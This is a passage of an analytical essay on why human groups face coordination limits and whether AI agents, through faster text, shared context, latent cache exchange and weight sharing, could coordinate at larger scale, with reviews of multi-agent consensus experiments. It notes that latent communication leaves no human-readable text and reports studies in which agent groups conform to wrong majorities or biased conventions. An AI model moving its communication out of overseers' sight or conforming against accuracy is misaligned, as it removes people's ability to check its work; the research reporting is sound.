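Their manager now adds five people, who need four weeks to learn the project. Training them takes up half of the original team's working hours, so the team completes 360 hours of work in those four weeks. After that all ten can work, but each has nine links and only 31 hours left a week, or 310 for the team. They finish after 8.6 weeks, so the extra people helped. If the newcomers need eight weeks to learn the project instead, the team finishes after 11.5 weeks, later than it would have without them. Brooks's law therefore holds when training takes long compared with the time remaining.

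If the extra links took no time, the project would take 8 weeks or 11, only about half a week less in each case. Training matters far more than communication in a team of this size. In larger teams, communication takes up the most time. If 41 people all deal with each other, each has 40 links and no time left for work. Researchers sometimes summarise such losses in a parallelisation exponent, which is 1 if doubling the workers doubles the speed.

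### What economists think hierarchies are for

The economist Luis Garicano argued in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) that a hierarchy saves experts' time, as well as reducing the number of links between people. Learning to solve rare problems takes time and effort, so it would be wasteful for everyone to do it. Front-line workers therefore learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who pass the hardest ones to specialists who are rarer still. Many hospitals work this way, with nurses, general doctors and surgeons.

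Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and can solve a share q of them, and an expert needs h hours to hear and answer each of the others. One expert can then support

1 / (h(1 − q))

workers. If workers solve 90% of their problems and each question takes the expert 15 minutes, the expert can support 40 of them. If better communication halves the time to 7.5 minutes, the expert can support 80.

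But when asking the expert gets easier, people may respond by learning less. If workers now solve only 80% of their problems themselves, the expert can again support only 40 workers. The organisation still gains because it spends less on training, but it doesn't grow, and its workers depend more on the expert. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues found signs of this among American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014). Firms with internal data networks gave workers and plant managers less autonomy, as the theory predicts, though the study shows only a correlation. Faster communication may therefore centralise decisions as well as enlarge groups.

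In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that how finely people divide their work usually depends more on the cost of coordinating specialists than on the size of the market. Adam Smith had said that market size sets the limit, because a village can't keep a full-time specialist busy. But a big city has many children's doctors who do much the same work. If market size were the only limit, they could divide childhood diseases among themselves until each had a different specialty.

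In their model, each person's output in a team of n specialists is

B(n) − C(n)

where B is the benefit of specialising and C is the cost of coordination. The best team size is where one more specialist adds as much to C as to B. A team can therefore grow because coordination becomes cheaper or because specialising becomes more valuable. Becker and Murphy expect growing knowledge to have the second effect, which may help to explain why research teams have grown. Their coordination costs also go well beyond communication. They include members who shirk, and members who hold out for a bigger share once the others depend on them.

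### Coordination without conversation

Members of the largest human groups hardly communicate with each other, which is the most serious objection to premise (1), that slow communication limits human groups. Millions of strangers help produce a city's food, and almost none of them ever speak to each other.

Friedrich Hayek explained how this is possible in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He asked readers to imagine that a source of tin disappears, or that someone finds a new use for it. The price of tin rises, so people who use tin use less of it, and those who make substitutes produce more. They need to know only the new price, not what caused it.

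If a price can settle at any of 1,000 equally likely levels, learning it takes only about 10 bits, which a person can process in about one second by Zheng and Meister's estimate. Everyone can receive the same number, so the sender's effort doesn't grow with the group.

Laws and standards let people coordinate with even fewer messages. Shipping containers have standard dimensions and corner fittings, so a dockworker in Rotterdam can move a container from Shanghai onto a lorry without consulting the people who packed the container or designed the lorry. Contract law lets strangers trade without first working out what happens if one of them breaks a promise.

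Hayek also thought that more communication with a central planner wouldn't replace prices. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship has space this week or which machine is about to fail. The statistics that reach a planner leave out these details. This is partly a problem of bandwidth, since one reason planners rely on statistics is that they could never read all the details. But some of this knowledge consists of judgements that people make only when a situation arises, so they couldn't report it in advance through any channel.

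The objection defeats the version of premise (1) that says slow communication sets a maximum size for human groups in general, because a market has no obvious maximum size. But an aircraft maker can learn from prices only what an engine costs, not where to attach it to the wing. If the engineers move that attachment point, the people who design the wing, the fuel lines and the undercarriage may all have to change their plans. Ronald Coase observed in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that using a market also has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts, and that firms exist partly to avoid them. Standards can take years to agree on and may fit badly when circumstances change.

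So premise (1) holds best for groups that have to keep adjusting their members' work to fit together, such as the designers of a new aircraft or an army in battle. It is weak for groups whose members can rely on stable rules or prices. A market also has no particular goal and nobody in charge, so its size doesn't give anyone the kind of power a commander has over an army.

### Which limits faster messages would relieve

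Faster messages would help most where people wait for information that others already have and could easily send. Answers would travel through a hierarchy with less delay, and each manager could handle more subordinates, so the organisation would need fewer layers. But this only works if people can also take in messages faster. Email already crosses the world in seconds, and a manager who gets 100 replies still needs time to read them.

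Faster communication would not by itself fix poor incentives. The ten fishing fleets could already talk to each other, and they overfished anyway. Faster messages could help them catch a cheat sooner, which matters if someone can then impose a fine, but would not change the profit from cheating.

Trust also limits groups, because it affects what people are willing to say. The U.S. Army manual warns that commanders whose subordinates fear giving bad news will be poorly informed. A faster channel would only bring these commanders misleading reports sooner. People build trust largely by watching what others do when honesty is costly, and faster messages don't make those occasions come sooner. The need for trust also affects how much a group would gain from raising Dunbar's number, if it exists. *Reflecting on Dunbar’s numbers* lists time, memory, motivation and cognitive ability as constraints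 on relationships, and a faster channel directly relieves only the shortage of time.

More communication can even harm a group that needs its members to try different things. James Evans, one of the researchers behind the 2019 study of team size, told UChicago News (*Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*) that funders should support many small and largely disconnected projects, because most will fail and nobody knows which will succeed. The dispute over the disruption index weakens his evidence but not this reasoning. If a hundred teams hear at once that one approach looks promising, they may all adopt it and abandon an alternative that would have worked better.

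The hardest limit to remove is knowledge that people can't write down, which a successor can rebuild only through practice. This is one reason Brooks's newcomers can take so long to train. They can read every document in a week and still not know which parts of the program tend to break, and getting explanations a thousand times faster would hardly shorten their training.

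## How AI systems pass information to one another

Software can copy an AI agent within seconds, along with everything the agent has read, whereas an engineer can't copy what she knows into her successor's head. Premise (2), that AI systems have much faster channels among themselves, relies on abilities like this as well as on fast messages. The table lists the main channels, roughly from slowest to fastest.

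| Channel | What the sender passes on | What the receiver must do | What the two must have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | Tokens | Read them | A language |
| Shared board or files | Tokens, written once for everyone | Find the relevant ones and read them | A language and access to the same storage |
| Copied context | Everything the sender has read and written | Continue from that point | The same weights, if the receiver is to skip the reading |
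| Latent communication | Internal numerical states | Load them and continue | The same weights, or software that translates |
| Weight sharing | Changes to the weights | Apply the average change | The same architecture and closely matching weights |

### Messages and shared files

Current products use text. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) describes it as the only channel in every deployed system of this kind, because it is the one representation all models share. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) also says deployed systems rely exclusively on natural language. It is hard to verify that every system does, because companies keep many details of their products secret, but Sumner's instances and the coding agents in CooperBench did communicate through text.

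A language model writes a message one token at a time, and the receiving model processes those tokens from scratch. *KVMARK* (2026) points out that this process discards all of the sender's internal states. Suppose an agent considers three explanations for a bug and reports the most likely one. Its partner doesn't learn that the second was almost as good unless the agent writes that too.

AI systems can send a message to a chosen recipient, or they can leave a post on a shared board or a file in a shared folder for anyone who looks. With a shared post or file, the writer doesn't have to know who needs the information, and the text remains available after the writer has finished. But the information only helps readers who know where to look and do so. Sumner's porting guide, for example, worked because he told every instance to follow it.

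### How fast AI agents write

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes 100 of them a second. If all tokens were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so the model could convey at most about 1,660 bits a second.

The true rate is lower because text is predictable. An English token averages roughly four characters, so at Zheng and Meister's round figure of 1 bit per character it carries about 4 bits. On these assumptions, the model writes 400 bits a second, which is about 90 times the rate of an average typist (about 4 bits a second) and 26 times that of someone reading aloud (about 15). A receiver that is a copy of the sender can probably predict the text better than a person can, so it gains even less information from each token.

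Agents do other things besides writing. Sumner's 690 million tokens in 11 days average about 730 a second for the whole team, or 11 for each instance if all 64 had run throughout.

Writing speed therefore gives AI agents an advantage over people of perhaps 100 times, far below the millions or billions that Hinton claims. Any larger advantage has to come from reading, copying or weight sharing.

A model reads faster than it writes because it can process the tokens of a text it receives in parallel but must finish each token it writes before starting the next. The manager who asked 100 colleagues for 100 words each needed 42 minutes to read their replies. At an assumed but plausible speed of 10,000 tokens a second, an agent would read the same replies in little more than a second.

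### What happens when everyone reads everything

Agents read quickly, but there is still a limit to how much they can read. Suppose 1,000 agents work in rounds, and in each round every agent posts 200 tokens to a shared board and reads the whole board. Each agent then has to read 200,000 tokens per round, which would take a person about 11 hours, and the group reads 200 million tokens in total.

At the speeds assumed above, each agent takes two seconds to write its post and 20 seconds to read everyone else's. If the agents keep everything they have read, five rounds fill a million-token context window. Doubling the group to 2,000 agents would double what each agent has to read and quadruple the group's total reading. In the formula for a group's output given earlier, aNᵝ − cN², faster reading reduces c, but the output lost to coordination, cN², still grows with the square of the group's size.

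The agents could reduce the load with summaries by forming 25 groups of 40, with each agent reading the 40 posts from its own group and one 200-token summary from every group. That comes to 65 texts, or 13,000 tokens, about a fifteenth of the original load. But each summary has to condense 8,000 tokens into 200. If one agent mentions in passing that a test database has moved, the summary may leave this out, and an agent in another group may spend an hour looking for the database. A mistake in a summary also misleads the entire team at once. Waiting for the summaries adds another delay to every round.

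Routing means sending each message only to the agents it concerns. If every post goes to 20 agents, each agent reads 20 posts on average, or 4,000 tokens. Routing works well when the sender, or the software that directs messages, knows which tasks depend on each other. If nobody has noticed a dependency, the agent that needs the message never receives it.

With selective reading, the receiver chooses what to read. Each agent might scan 1,000 titles of ten tokens and open the 20 posts that look useful, for a total of 14,000 tokens. It can discover something that no sender would have thought to send it, but it will miss a useful post with a dull title and can't search for help with a problem it doesn't know it has.

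Human organisations make similar compromises, but AI agents can put them off until the group is larger because they read faster. When every agent reads the whole board, total reading grows with the square of the number of agents, so reading a thousand times faster allows only about 32 times as many agents for the same total reading time (32² ≈ 1,000). If the agents read in parallel and only the length of each round matters, the group can grow a thousandfold, but total computation then grows a millionfold.

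### Copying an agent's context

Agents have less to explain to one another when they share a history. A developer can pause an agent that has spent an hour studying a program and start 50 new instances from that point. Each instance starts with everything the original had read and written, so the original doesn't have to decide what to tell them.

If the developer copies only the text, each new instance has to process it again. For 100,000 tokens, that takes ten seconds at the speed assumed above, and all 50 instances can do it at the same time. The developer can skip this step by copying the internal states the original computed while reading, as long as the new instances have the same weights. Companies that run language models already store such states to avoid reprocessing a long text that many requests share. Copying the states saves time and money but gives the receiver nothing it couldn't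 have computed from the text.

The 50 copies also inherit the original's mistakes. If it misunderstood how the program saves files, they all start with the same misunderstanding, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

Copying makes it easy for one agent to inform many others, but it doesn't make it easy to gather what those agents later learn. As they work, each instance fills its own context window with different material. If 50 instances each add 20,000 tokens, the combined material is a million tokens long, and an agent or a person has to read or condense it.

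### Latent communication

Latent communication means passing a model's internal numerical states to another model instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of 18 such methods, distinguishes several kinds of state that a sender can pass on:

- **Embeddings** are the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter a model. A sender can pass on a weighted mixture of several, so it doesn't have to settle on one word.
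- **Hidden states** are the lists of numbers that the model computes from these as it processes the text, layer by layer.
- **Key-value caches**, or KV caches, store part of the result of this processing so that the model doesn't have to repeat it for each new token. For every token and layer, the "key" helps the model decide how relevant that token is to what it is doing now, and the "value" holds what the token contributes.

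A model that receives another model's KV cache can continue as if it had read the sender's text itself. As *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains, the software joins the sender's cache to the cache of the receiver's own instructions at each layer, and the receiver then writes as usual. The software also has to renumber the positions, because the receiver needs a single continuous sequence. For example, if the sender's cache covers positions 1 to 500 and the receiver's instructions cover 1 to 100, both contain a position 1.

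Some methods also let the sender work without producing text. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) describes one such method, LatentMAS, in which the agent reads its input and then takes a number of "latent steps", each producing an internal state but no token. The agent then passes on the cache for every position at every layer. Because the latent steps produce no tokens, they leave no text for a person to read.

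These caches are enormous. Take a model with 32 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers in each key or value. One token then takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers

At 16 bits per number, the model's key-value cache takes about a million bits per token, compared with at most 17 for the token itself. The cache for 100,000 tokens is about 13 gigabytes, which a link of 100 billion bits a second would carry in about one second.

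However, most of these bits give the receiver no new information, because a copy of the sender could compute the cache of any ordinary text from the text itself. Sending the cache helps when the alternative is a short message that leaves something out, or when processing the full text would take too long. Latent steps are different because the receiver could reproduce them only by repeating the sender's thinking as well as its reading. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication* notes that caches are highly redundant, and *KVMARK* describes a method by Li and colleagues that passes on only 10% to 20% of the positions.

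The sender and receiver have to match closely. *KVMARK* notes that agents with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and connections, have caches with compatible dimensions. *Agent Primitives* also requires the same weights, because otherwise the cache would have the right dimensions but its numbers would represent something different in the receiver. Different models generally need a learned translation between their caches, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026).

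In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a small adapter to do this translation. An earlier method, Cache-to-Cache, translated token by token, so both models had to have the same text in front of them. It is therefore unsuitable for most agent teams, whose members need to communicate because they have read different things. The new adapter instead passes on a summary of what the receiver doesn't yet have. In early experiments with models that had different contexts, communication was 8.5 times as fast as with text. F1, which measures how far an answer overlaps with the correct one, improved by 7.5%, and the rate of exactly correct answers by 23%. When both models had the same context, a 13-megabyte version of the adapter could be more accurate than a 956-megabyte Cache-to-Cache adapter.

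*KVMARK* also reports consistent gains in accuracy from latent communication, across mathematics, common-sense questions and programming. But *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which latent communication matched text but never beat it. It also cites an audit by Zhang and Emu (2026), which found that a team's overall accuracy doesn't reveal how much the latent message contributed. For example, a receiver might improve because the method gives it extra computation, rather than because of anything it learned from its partner. One way to check is to swap in a message from an unrelated problem and see whether accuracy falls.

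The gain in speed is therefore more convincing than the gain in accuracy, and it has an obvious cause, since the sender no longer has to write out its message token by token. But a speedup of 8.5 times is modest for a channel that can carry tens of thousands of times as many bits per token, and people can't easily check the messages sent this way.

### Hinton's argument about weight sharing

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the summary of a talk, Hinton describes thousands of identical agents that each study a different dataset. They share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights, rather than by sending messages, so each agent benefits from all the datasets after seeing only one.

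Hinton explained the mechanism in a 2025 podcast interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025). In his example, learning means that one artificial neuron gives another 2.5 "votes" for switching on instead of 2.4. If this change helps one copy of a model with its data, that copy passes the change on, and the others adjust the same connection. People can't do this because every brain has different neurons and connections, so a connection strength from one brain would be useless to another. They have to use sentences, which Hinton puts at about 100 bits each, equivalent to 20 words under the conversion used earlier.

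In another interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits". Dividing a trillion by 100 gives a ratio of ten billion. His own estimates of the advantage vary. The summary of his 2025 lecture in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* and a lecture clip in the University of Manitoba's *Are we designing AI to serve us—or replace us?* (2026) both give "millions of times more efficient", but in the 2025 podcast he said billions. These figures illustrate scale and are not measurements.

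Weight sharing would remove two limits of text. The first is the amount each copy has to read. The average of a thousand weight changes is no larger than a single change, so a copy can receive the combined result from a thousand others as easily as from one. The second is that some knowledge is hard to put into words. An agent that has learned to recognise badly designed programs may be no better than Brooks's engineers at explaining how, but sharing the change to its weights would pass on the skill without an explanation.

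### How much the copies actually learn

The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár has objected that sending a trillion bits does not mean a trillion bits have been learned, because each copy may learn little from each example, however large the resulting update.

Suppose one copy studies a 500-word page and sends the other copies the resulting change in its trillion weights. The page contains about 2,500 bits of information, using the earlier conversion. The change depends only on the starting weights, the page and the training procedure, so another copy with the same weights could produce it from the page. The update therefore can't contain more new information than the page, even though it takes up a trillion bits or more. To pass on a trillion bits of new information, the copies would have to study at least 200 billion words of text, which would take a person about 1,600 years to read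 without a break.

Training runs for large models do use text on that scale, so the argument describes a whole training run better than a single exchange. Weight sharing saves study time. If 1,000 copies each study a different million words, every copy gets the benefit of a billion words in the time it takes to study a million. Each copy therefore learns at most about 1,000 times faster, since there are 1,000 copies. Hinton's talk summary has a similar figure, with chatbots learning "thousands of times more than any one person".

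Averaging the connection strengths of many copies of a model can lose what a single copy learned. If a connection rises from 2.4 to 2.5 in one of 1,000 copies and stays at 2.4 in the rest, the average is only 2.4001. Averaging therefore works best for patterns that many copies encounter, such as the rules of grammar, and is worse at spreading a fact that one copy came across once, which a person could tell a colleague in a sentence.

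Averaging can also cancel out real differences. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an OhmyNews opinion piece on Hinton's claims, asks what should happen when one server's data favours lowering a weight and another's favours raising it. Cancelling these opposite signals is useful if they are noise. But if one copy has learned to move right for an ambulance and another to move left, each rule is correct in its own country, and the average may lose both. A large enough network can learn which rule applies where, but only if its training data indicates the country.

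The copies also have to match. Hinton's Bristol lecture refers to copies of "exactly the same neural network". Two small networks might learn separately to recognise animals, so that the first neuron responds to cats and the second to dogs in one network, and the reverse in the other. Both networks work, but averaging their weights may make each neuron respond weakly to both animals, so that the combined network can't tell them apart. Copies that start from the same weights and synchronise can often avoid this problem, but models from competing companies can't share weights this way, nor, usually, can two generations of a company's own model. These models can still learn from each other's outputs, as students learn from a teacher. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process" when he describes this method.

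Frequent synchronisation is practical within a data centre but not between, say, household robots, unless the updates are much smaller. A trillion weight changes at 16 bits each come to 16 trillion bits. A link of a trillion bits a second, the kind of speed Hinton has in mind, would carry them in 16 seconds. The home connection of 100 million bits a second from the earlier example would need about 44 hours.

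### What deployed agents learn from each other

Developers use weight sharing mainly to train models before release. Hinton's *Can the brain do weight-sharing?*, the abstract for a 2023 workshop talk, describes its purpose as letting copies of a model on different hardware process very large datasets in parallel. A model can therefore learn from far more text than any single machine could get through in a reasonable time.

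After a model is released, its weights normally stay the same. According to the *OhmyNews* piece, today's chatbots don't learn in real time, and training happens mostly when a company prepares a new version. Users may think otherwise because the software stores earlier conversations and later inserts them into the context window. If an instance working for one customer discovers a faster way to test a program, instances working for other customers don't automatically learn it. The piece quotes Hinton comparing digital copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them has learned, which is wrong as a description of deployed agents.

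The stronger objection is that somebody has to collect the copies' experience, turn it into training data, check the new weights and distribute them. Bostrom's billion copies that share an hour's learning would need all of this done every hour. The same piece makes a weaker objection, that copies on different computers often produce slightly different results, partly because of how the hardware rounds numbers. These differences are real, but the copies don't need to agree to the last digit for an average of their changes to be useful.

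Companies could shorten the cycle by training on their agents' work more often. They would have to keep one customer's confidential material out of answers to another, and prevent one agent's bad habit from spreading to all of them. Both risks call for caution, but neither is a permanent technical barrier, so the gap between Hinton's description and current products may narrow.

For now, deployed agents learn from each other mainly through text. An agent might note in a shared file that a test server restarts every night at two, so that the next agent to read the file avoids losing its work. Sharing text is fast, works between models from different companies, and lets a person correct a false note before it spreads. But the file grows as the agents add lessons. A thousand lessons of 200 tokens each come to 200,000 tokens, which every new instance has to read or search.

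## How many AI agents can reach agreement

Premise (3) is that faster channels let larger groups coordinate. Researchers have tested a small part of it by checking whether many AI agents can all settle on the same one of two options when nobody leads them and neither option is better. Drivers in a country solved this kind of problem when they all came to drive on the same side of the road.

### Choosing between two letters

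De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, assigned each agent in a group the letter k or the letter z, with half the group starting on each. Their software picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their current letters, and asked which "opinion" it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier turns and couldn't see its own previous choice. The researchers called the other agents its "friends" in the prompt but didn't ask it to agree with them. The software repeated the process until all the agents held the same letter or each had chosen about ten times. The researchers also had the labels swapped at random along the way to cancel out any preference for one letter.

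In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but didn't reach it in the time allowed. The researchers also started with a group of 150 Llama agents. Whenever a group failed to agree, they divided it by letter and ran each part again, until the parts were small enough to reach agreement. One of these parts had 25 agents.

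### The majority force

One formula describes almost all the models. It uses the average opinion

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

where N₊ agents hold the first opinion, N₋ hold the second, and N is the size of the group. An even split gives 0, full agreement gives 1 or −1, and 60 agents against 40 gives 0.2. The probability that the next agent chooses the first opinion is then about

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so P lies between 0 and 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0, they choose at random. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, each of which tends to point the way most of the others do. The formula fitted only GPT-3.5 Turbo badly, because that model sometimes went against small majorities.

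The first of two thresholds is β = 1. With 60 agents against 40, the next agent joins the larger side about 55% of the time if β is 0.5, 60% if β is 1, and 69% if β is 2. A lead therefore shrinks when β is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

A growing lead doesn't guarantee full agreement, because agents still sometimes pick the minority letter. Suppose β is 2. An agent that sees everyone else holding k will still choose z about once in 55 times. A group of 55 therefore has about one dissenter on average and often none, so it soon reaches full agreement. In a group of 1,000, about 20 agents hold z at any moment, and they would all have to switch back together by chance. In general, an agent goes against a unanimous group with a probability of about e^(−2β). That amounts to one agent in N when

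β ≈ (ln N) / 2

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the second threshold. De Marzo and colleagues reach it by a longer route, from the size of random fluctuations, and their calculation gives (ln 2N) / 2 before they simplify it. The theory therefore fixes group sizes only to within a factor of about two. By the simplified formula, a group of 1,000 needs a majority force of about 3.5.

This standard is also strict. A group of 1,000 agents counts as a failure even if 980 of them agree. That much agreement would not be enough for choosing which side of the road to drive on, but it would be enough for many other purposes.

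### Critical group sizes

For most of the models, β falls as the group grows, while the β needed for full agreement rises. The two meet at the critical group size. Below that size, the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so 10,000 agents would need about twice as many rounds as 100. Above it, the number of rounds grows exponentially, and full agreement becomes practically unreachable.

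De Marzo and colleagues put the critical size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose β was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia first released these results as a preprint in 2024, and *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. ScienceAlert reports the same four figures from the published version. In the preprint, they wrote that critical size "grows exponentially" with a model's capabilities, but the published abstract makes the more cautious claim that it grows rapidly. The press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, describes agreement among "up to 1,000" agents, which makes the largest group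 tested sound like the largest that can agree.

The change of wording seems right, because the version of GPT-4o the researchers tested came out a month after their version of GPT-4 Turbo, yet its critical size is about 12 times smaller. There is also little data for the largest sizes. The researchers timed how long groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree, but they did this just three times with 500 agents and once with 1,000. Two of the five versions of the prompt also made Llama 3 70B behave so differently that the formula no longer fitted.

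The limits don't seem to arise because weaker models can't tell which letter is more common in a long list. In a test without the friends and opinions, the models had to name the most frequent letter in a sequence. In the harder version, with 501 letters and a nearly even split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, GPT-4o 76% and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. GPT-3.5 Turbo can therefore find the majority at least as well as the other two but doesn't follow it, which suggests that the majority force measures a tendency to conform more than an ability to count.

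### Tests on newer models

All ten models in the original study are old. The newest dates from June 2024. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran nearly the same experiment on nine models, among them GPT-5 mini, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and several from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. This time most of the opinions had a meaning, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", so an agent could favour one from the start. The researchers added this leaning to the formula as a number h:

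P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

In three of the models, the majority force, β, stayed about the same or rose slightly as group size increased from 20 to 500, whereas in the earlier study it usually fell. The agents' own leanings became weaker in larger groups. If β really doesn't fall with size in newer models, their critical sizes could be much larger than those of GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B.

But the two experiments aren't directly comparable. When opinions are meaningful, a shared leaning helps push everyone to the same side, and the researchers didn't calculate critical sizes. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and minimised it elsewhere. Agents doing real work often use such reasoning, which could make them more or less likely to follow a crowd.

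The newer study is more informative about whether a group agrees on the right thing. In one test, 50 Gemma 3 agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly split, they always moved towards self-identification, but nearly every run ended on biological sex classification if 90% of them started there. In a choice between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", agents using the same model always returned to renewable energy, because the model's leaning towards it was strong enough to overcome a starting majority for fossil fuels.

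Their formula gives the strength of leaning needed to do this. If β is 2, a group can stay stuck on option B even though each member would choose option A up to 74% of the time when shown an even split. Groups of the larger Gemma 3 model could get stuck this way on more than 60% of the 100 opinion pairs, and groups of GPT-5 mini on about 30%. A strong majority force therefore helps a group agree on a letter but makes it harder to leave a bad starting position.

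### The comparison with Dunbar's number

De Marzo and colleagues compare their critical sizes with Dunbar's number, which they put at about 200, and conclude from this that the best models coordinate "beyond human scale".

The comparison with people is weak, mainly because no human group was given the same task. An audience of 1,000 people who could see a running tally of votes for k and z might well settle on one letter within minutes. Dunbar's number concerns how many people someone can know, but the agents don't know each other, and they couldn't have recognised each other because the software kept giving them new random names. People also share conventions in groups far larger than 200, as drivers do.

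The agents also had no reason to disagree. If half of them had needed k for their work and the other half z, a strong tendency to follow the majority would have produced agreement but left one half without what it needed. Agents that cared about their own work might not have followed the majority.

They also had no work to divide. If 100 agents have to edit 100 files, one each, every agent must choose a file that nobody else has chosen, so following the majority is the worst possible rule. Copying each other's choices more often would not have helped the agents in CooperBench, who overwrote each other's code.

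De Marzo accepts much of this. He told Dolan (2026) in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". He also expects adding goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible if the agents share a goal, but not if their goals conflict.

Following the majority can also make a group less accurate. Dolan describes a follow-up in which models compared the lengths of lines. They were right every time when they answered alone, but they often chose the wrong line after reading that the other participants had all chosen it, especially if the prompt described the others as scientists or judges rather than children.

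### Agents that meet in pairs

Agents can also form a convention without seeing the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed this in 2025 with the naming game, in which two agents at a time choose a name without knowing each other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points otherwise. Each agent remembers its last few meetings, and the prompt doesn't mention a wider group. Groups of tens of agents still settled on a single name. The groups also favoured particular names, even when individual agents had no preference at the start.

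In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the same game to study how the number of agents affects the outcome. Agents chose between two words, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent remembered five meetings. The researchers tested four models with 11 word pairs that have social associations, such as "her" and "his".

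Running thousands of agents for hundreds of rounds would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated them instead. With two words and five remembered meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers presented each memory to the model, recorded how likely it was to choose each word, and used the resulting table to simulate the agents. The simulations agreed closely with direct runs of the models. However, the table captures only what a model does in this game, and the prompt asked the model to predict a player's next choice as an outside observer, partly to avoid triggering its safety training.

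In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- **Amplification:** Llama 3.1 agents already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups settled on it more often than the individual preference would suggest.
- **Creation:** GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups usually settled on "African".
- **Reversal:** Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups usually settled on "gay". This happened only in groups of six or more.

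Different models could also move in opposite directions from almost the same starting point. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

Group size mostly affected how predictable the result was. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 60% with three agents to 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and nearly 100% with 1,000. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time gives a majority of heads in 57% of sets of three tosses, but in 99.9% of sets of 1,001. A few chance choices at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but they mostly cancel out in a large one, so even a weak tendency usually decides the outcome.

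An agent's bias changes because its choice depends on what it remembers, so the coin, with its fixed bias, can't explain reversal. Llama 3.1 chooses "straight" more often when its memory is empty, but after some mixed meetings it may favour the other word. Small groups can settle on a word before this later tendency has much effect, while larger groups use both words for longer, so the tendency can have more influence.

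The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another. A safety test on one agent, or even ten, could therefore miss what a thousand would do. However, Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean only that a group's choice differs from its members' initial preference, not that it conflicts with human values.

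These results seem to contradict those of De Marzo and colleagues, who found that large groups stop agreeing. In the naming game, nearly all groups agreed at every size, though large Llama groups often failed to settle on two of the word pairs. The results probably differ because of what each agent reads. In the letter experiment, the list of other agents gets longer as the group grows, and most models follow a longer list less closely. In the naming game, an agent remembers five meetings whether the group has ten members or 10,000, so its behaviour doesn't change with the group's size. The naming game also gives agents points for matching their partners, which the letter experiment does not.

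### Guessing a flag from a fragment

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) gave agents a question with a right answer, which makes their agreement easier to judge. The researchers hid the flag of one of 28 countries and showed each agent a random fragment covering a sixteenth of it. Some fragments identify the country, while others fit several. Yemen's flag has red, white and black stripes, for example, so an agent that sees only red and white may think of Austria.

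In the main experiment, the software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and one told the other its guess with a one-sentence reason. Each agent kept up to eight such messages in memory and could always see its own fragment. All the agents were copies of GPT-4o. The researchers ran about 40 games at each group size. Accuracy, measured as the average share of agents that ended with the right country, peaked at 16 agents and then declined.

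The table shows the percentage of games that ended in each outcome, including changes that can't be seen from the peak alone. The percentages are given as ranges because they depend on how much agreement counts as consensus (from 75% to 100%) and how large a camp must be for the group to count as split.

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
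| 4 | 50–53 | 26–34 | 13–24 |
| 8 | 47 | 5–24 | 26–45 |
| 16 | 50–53 | 0–11 | 18–45 |
| 32 | 42–47 | 0 | 32–55 |
| 64 | 37–42 | 0–5 | 34–55 |
| 128 | 38–41 | 0 | 57–59 |

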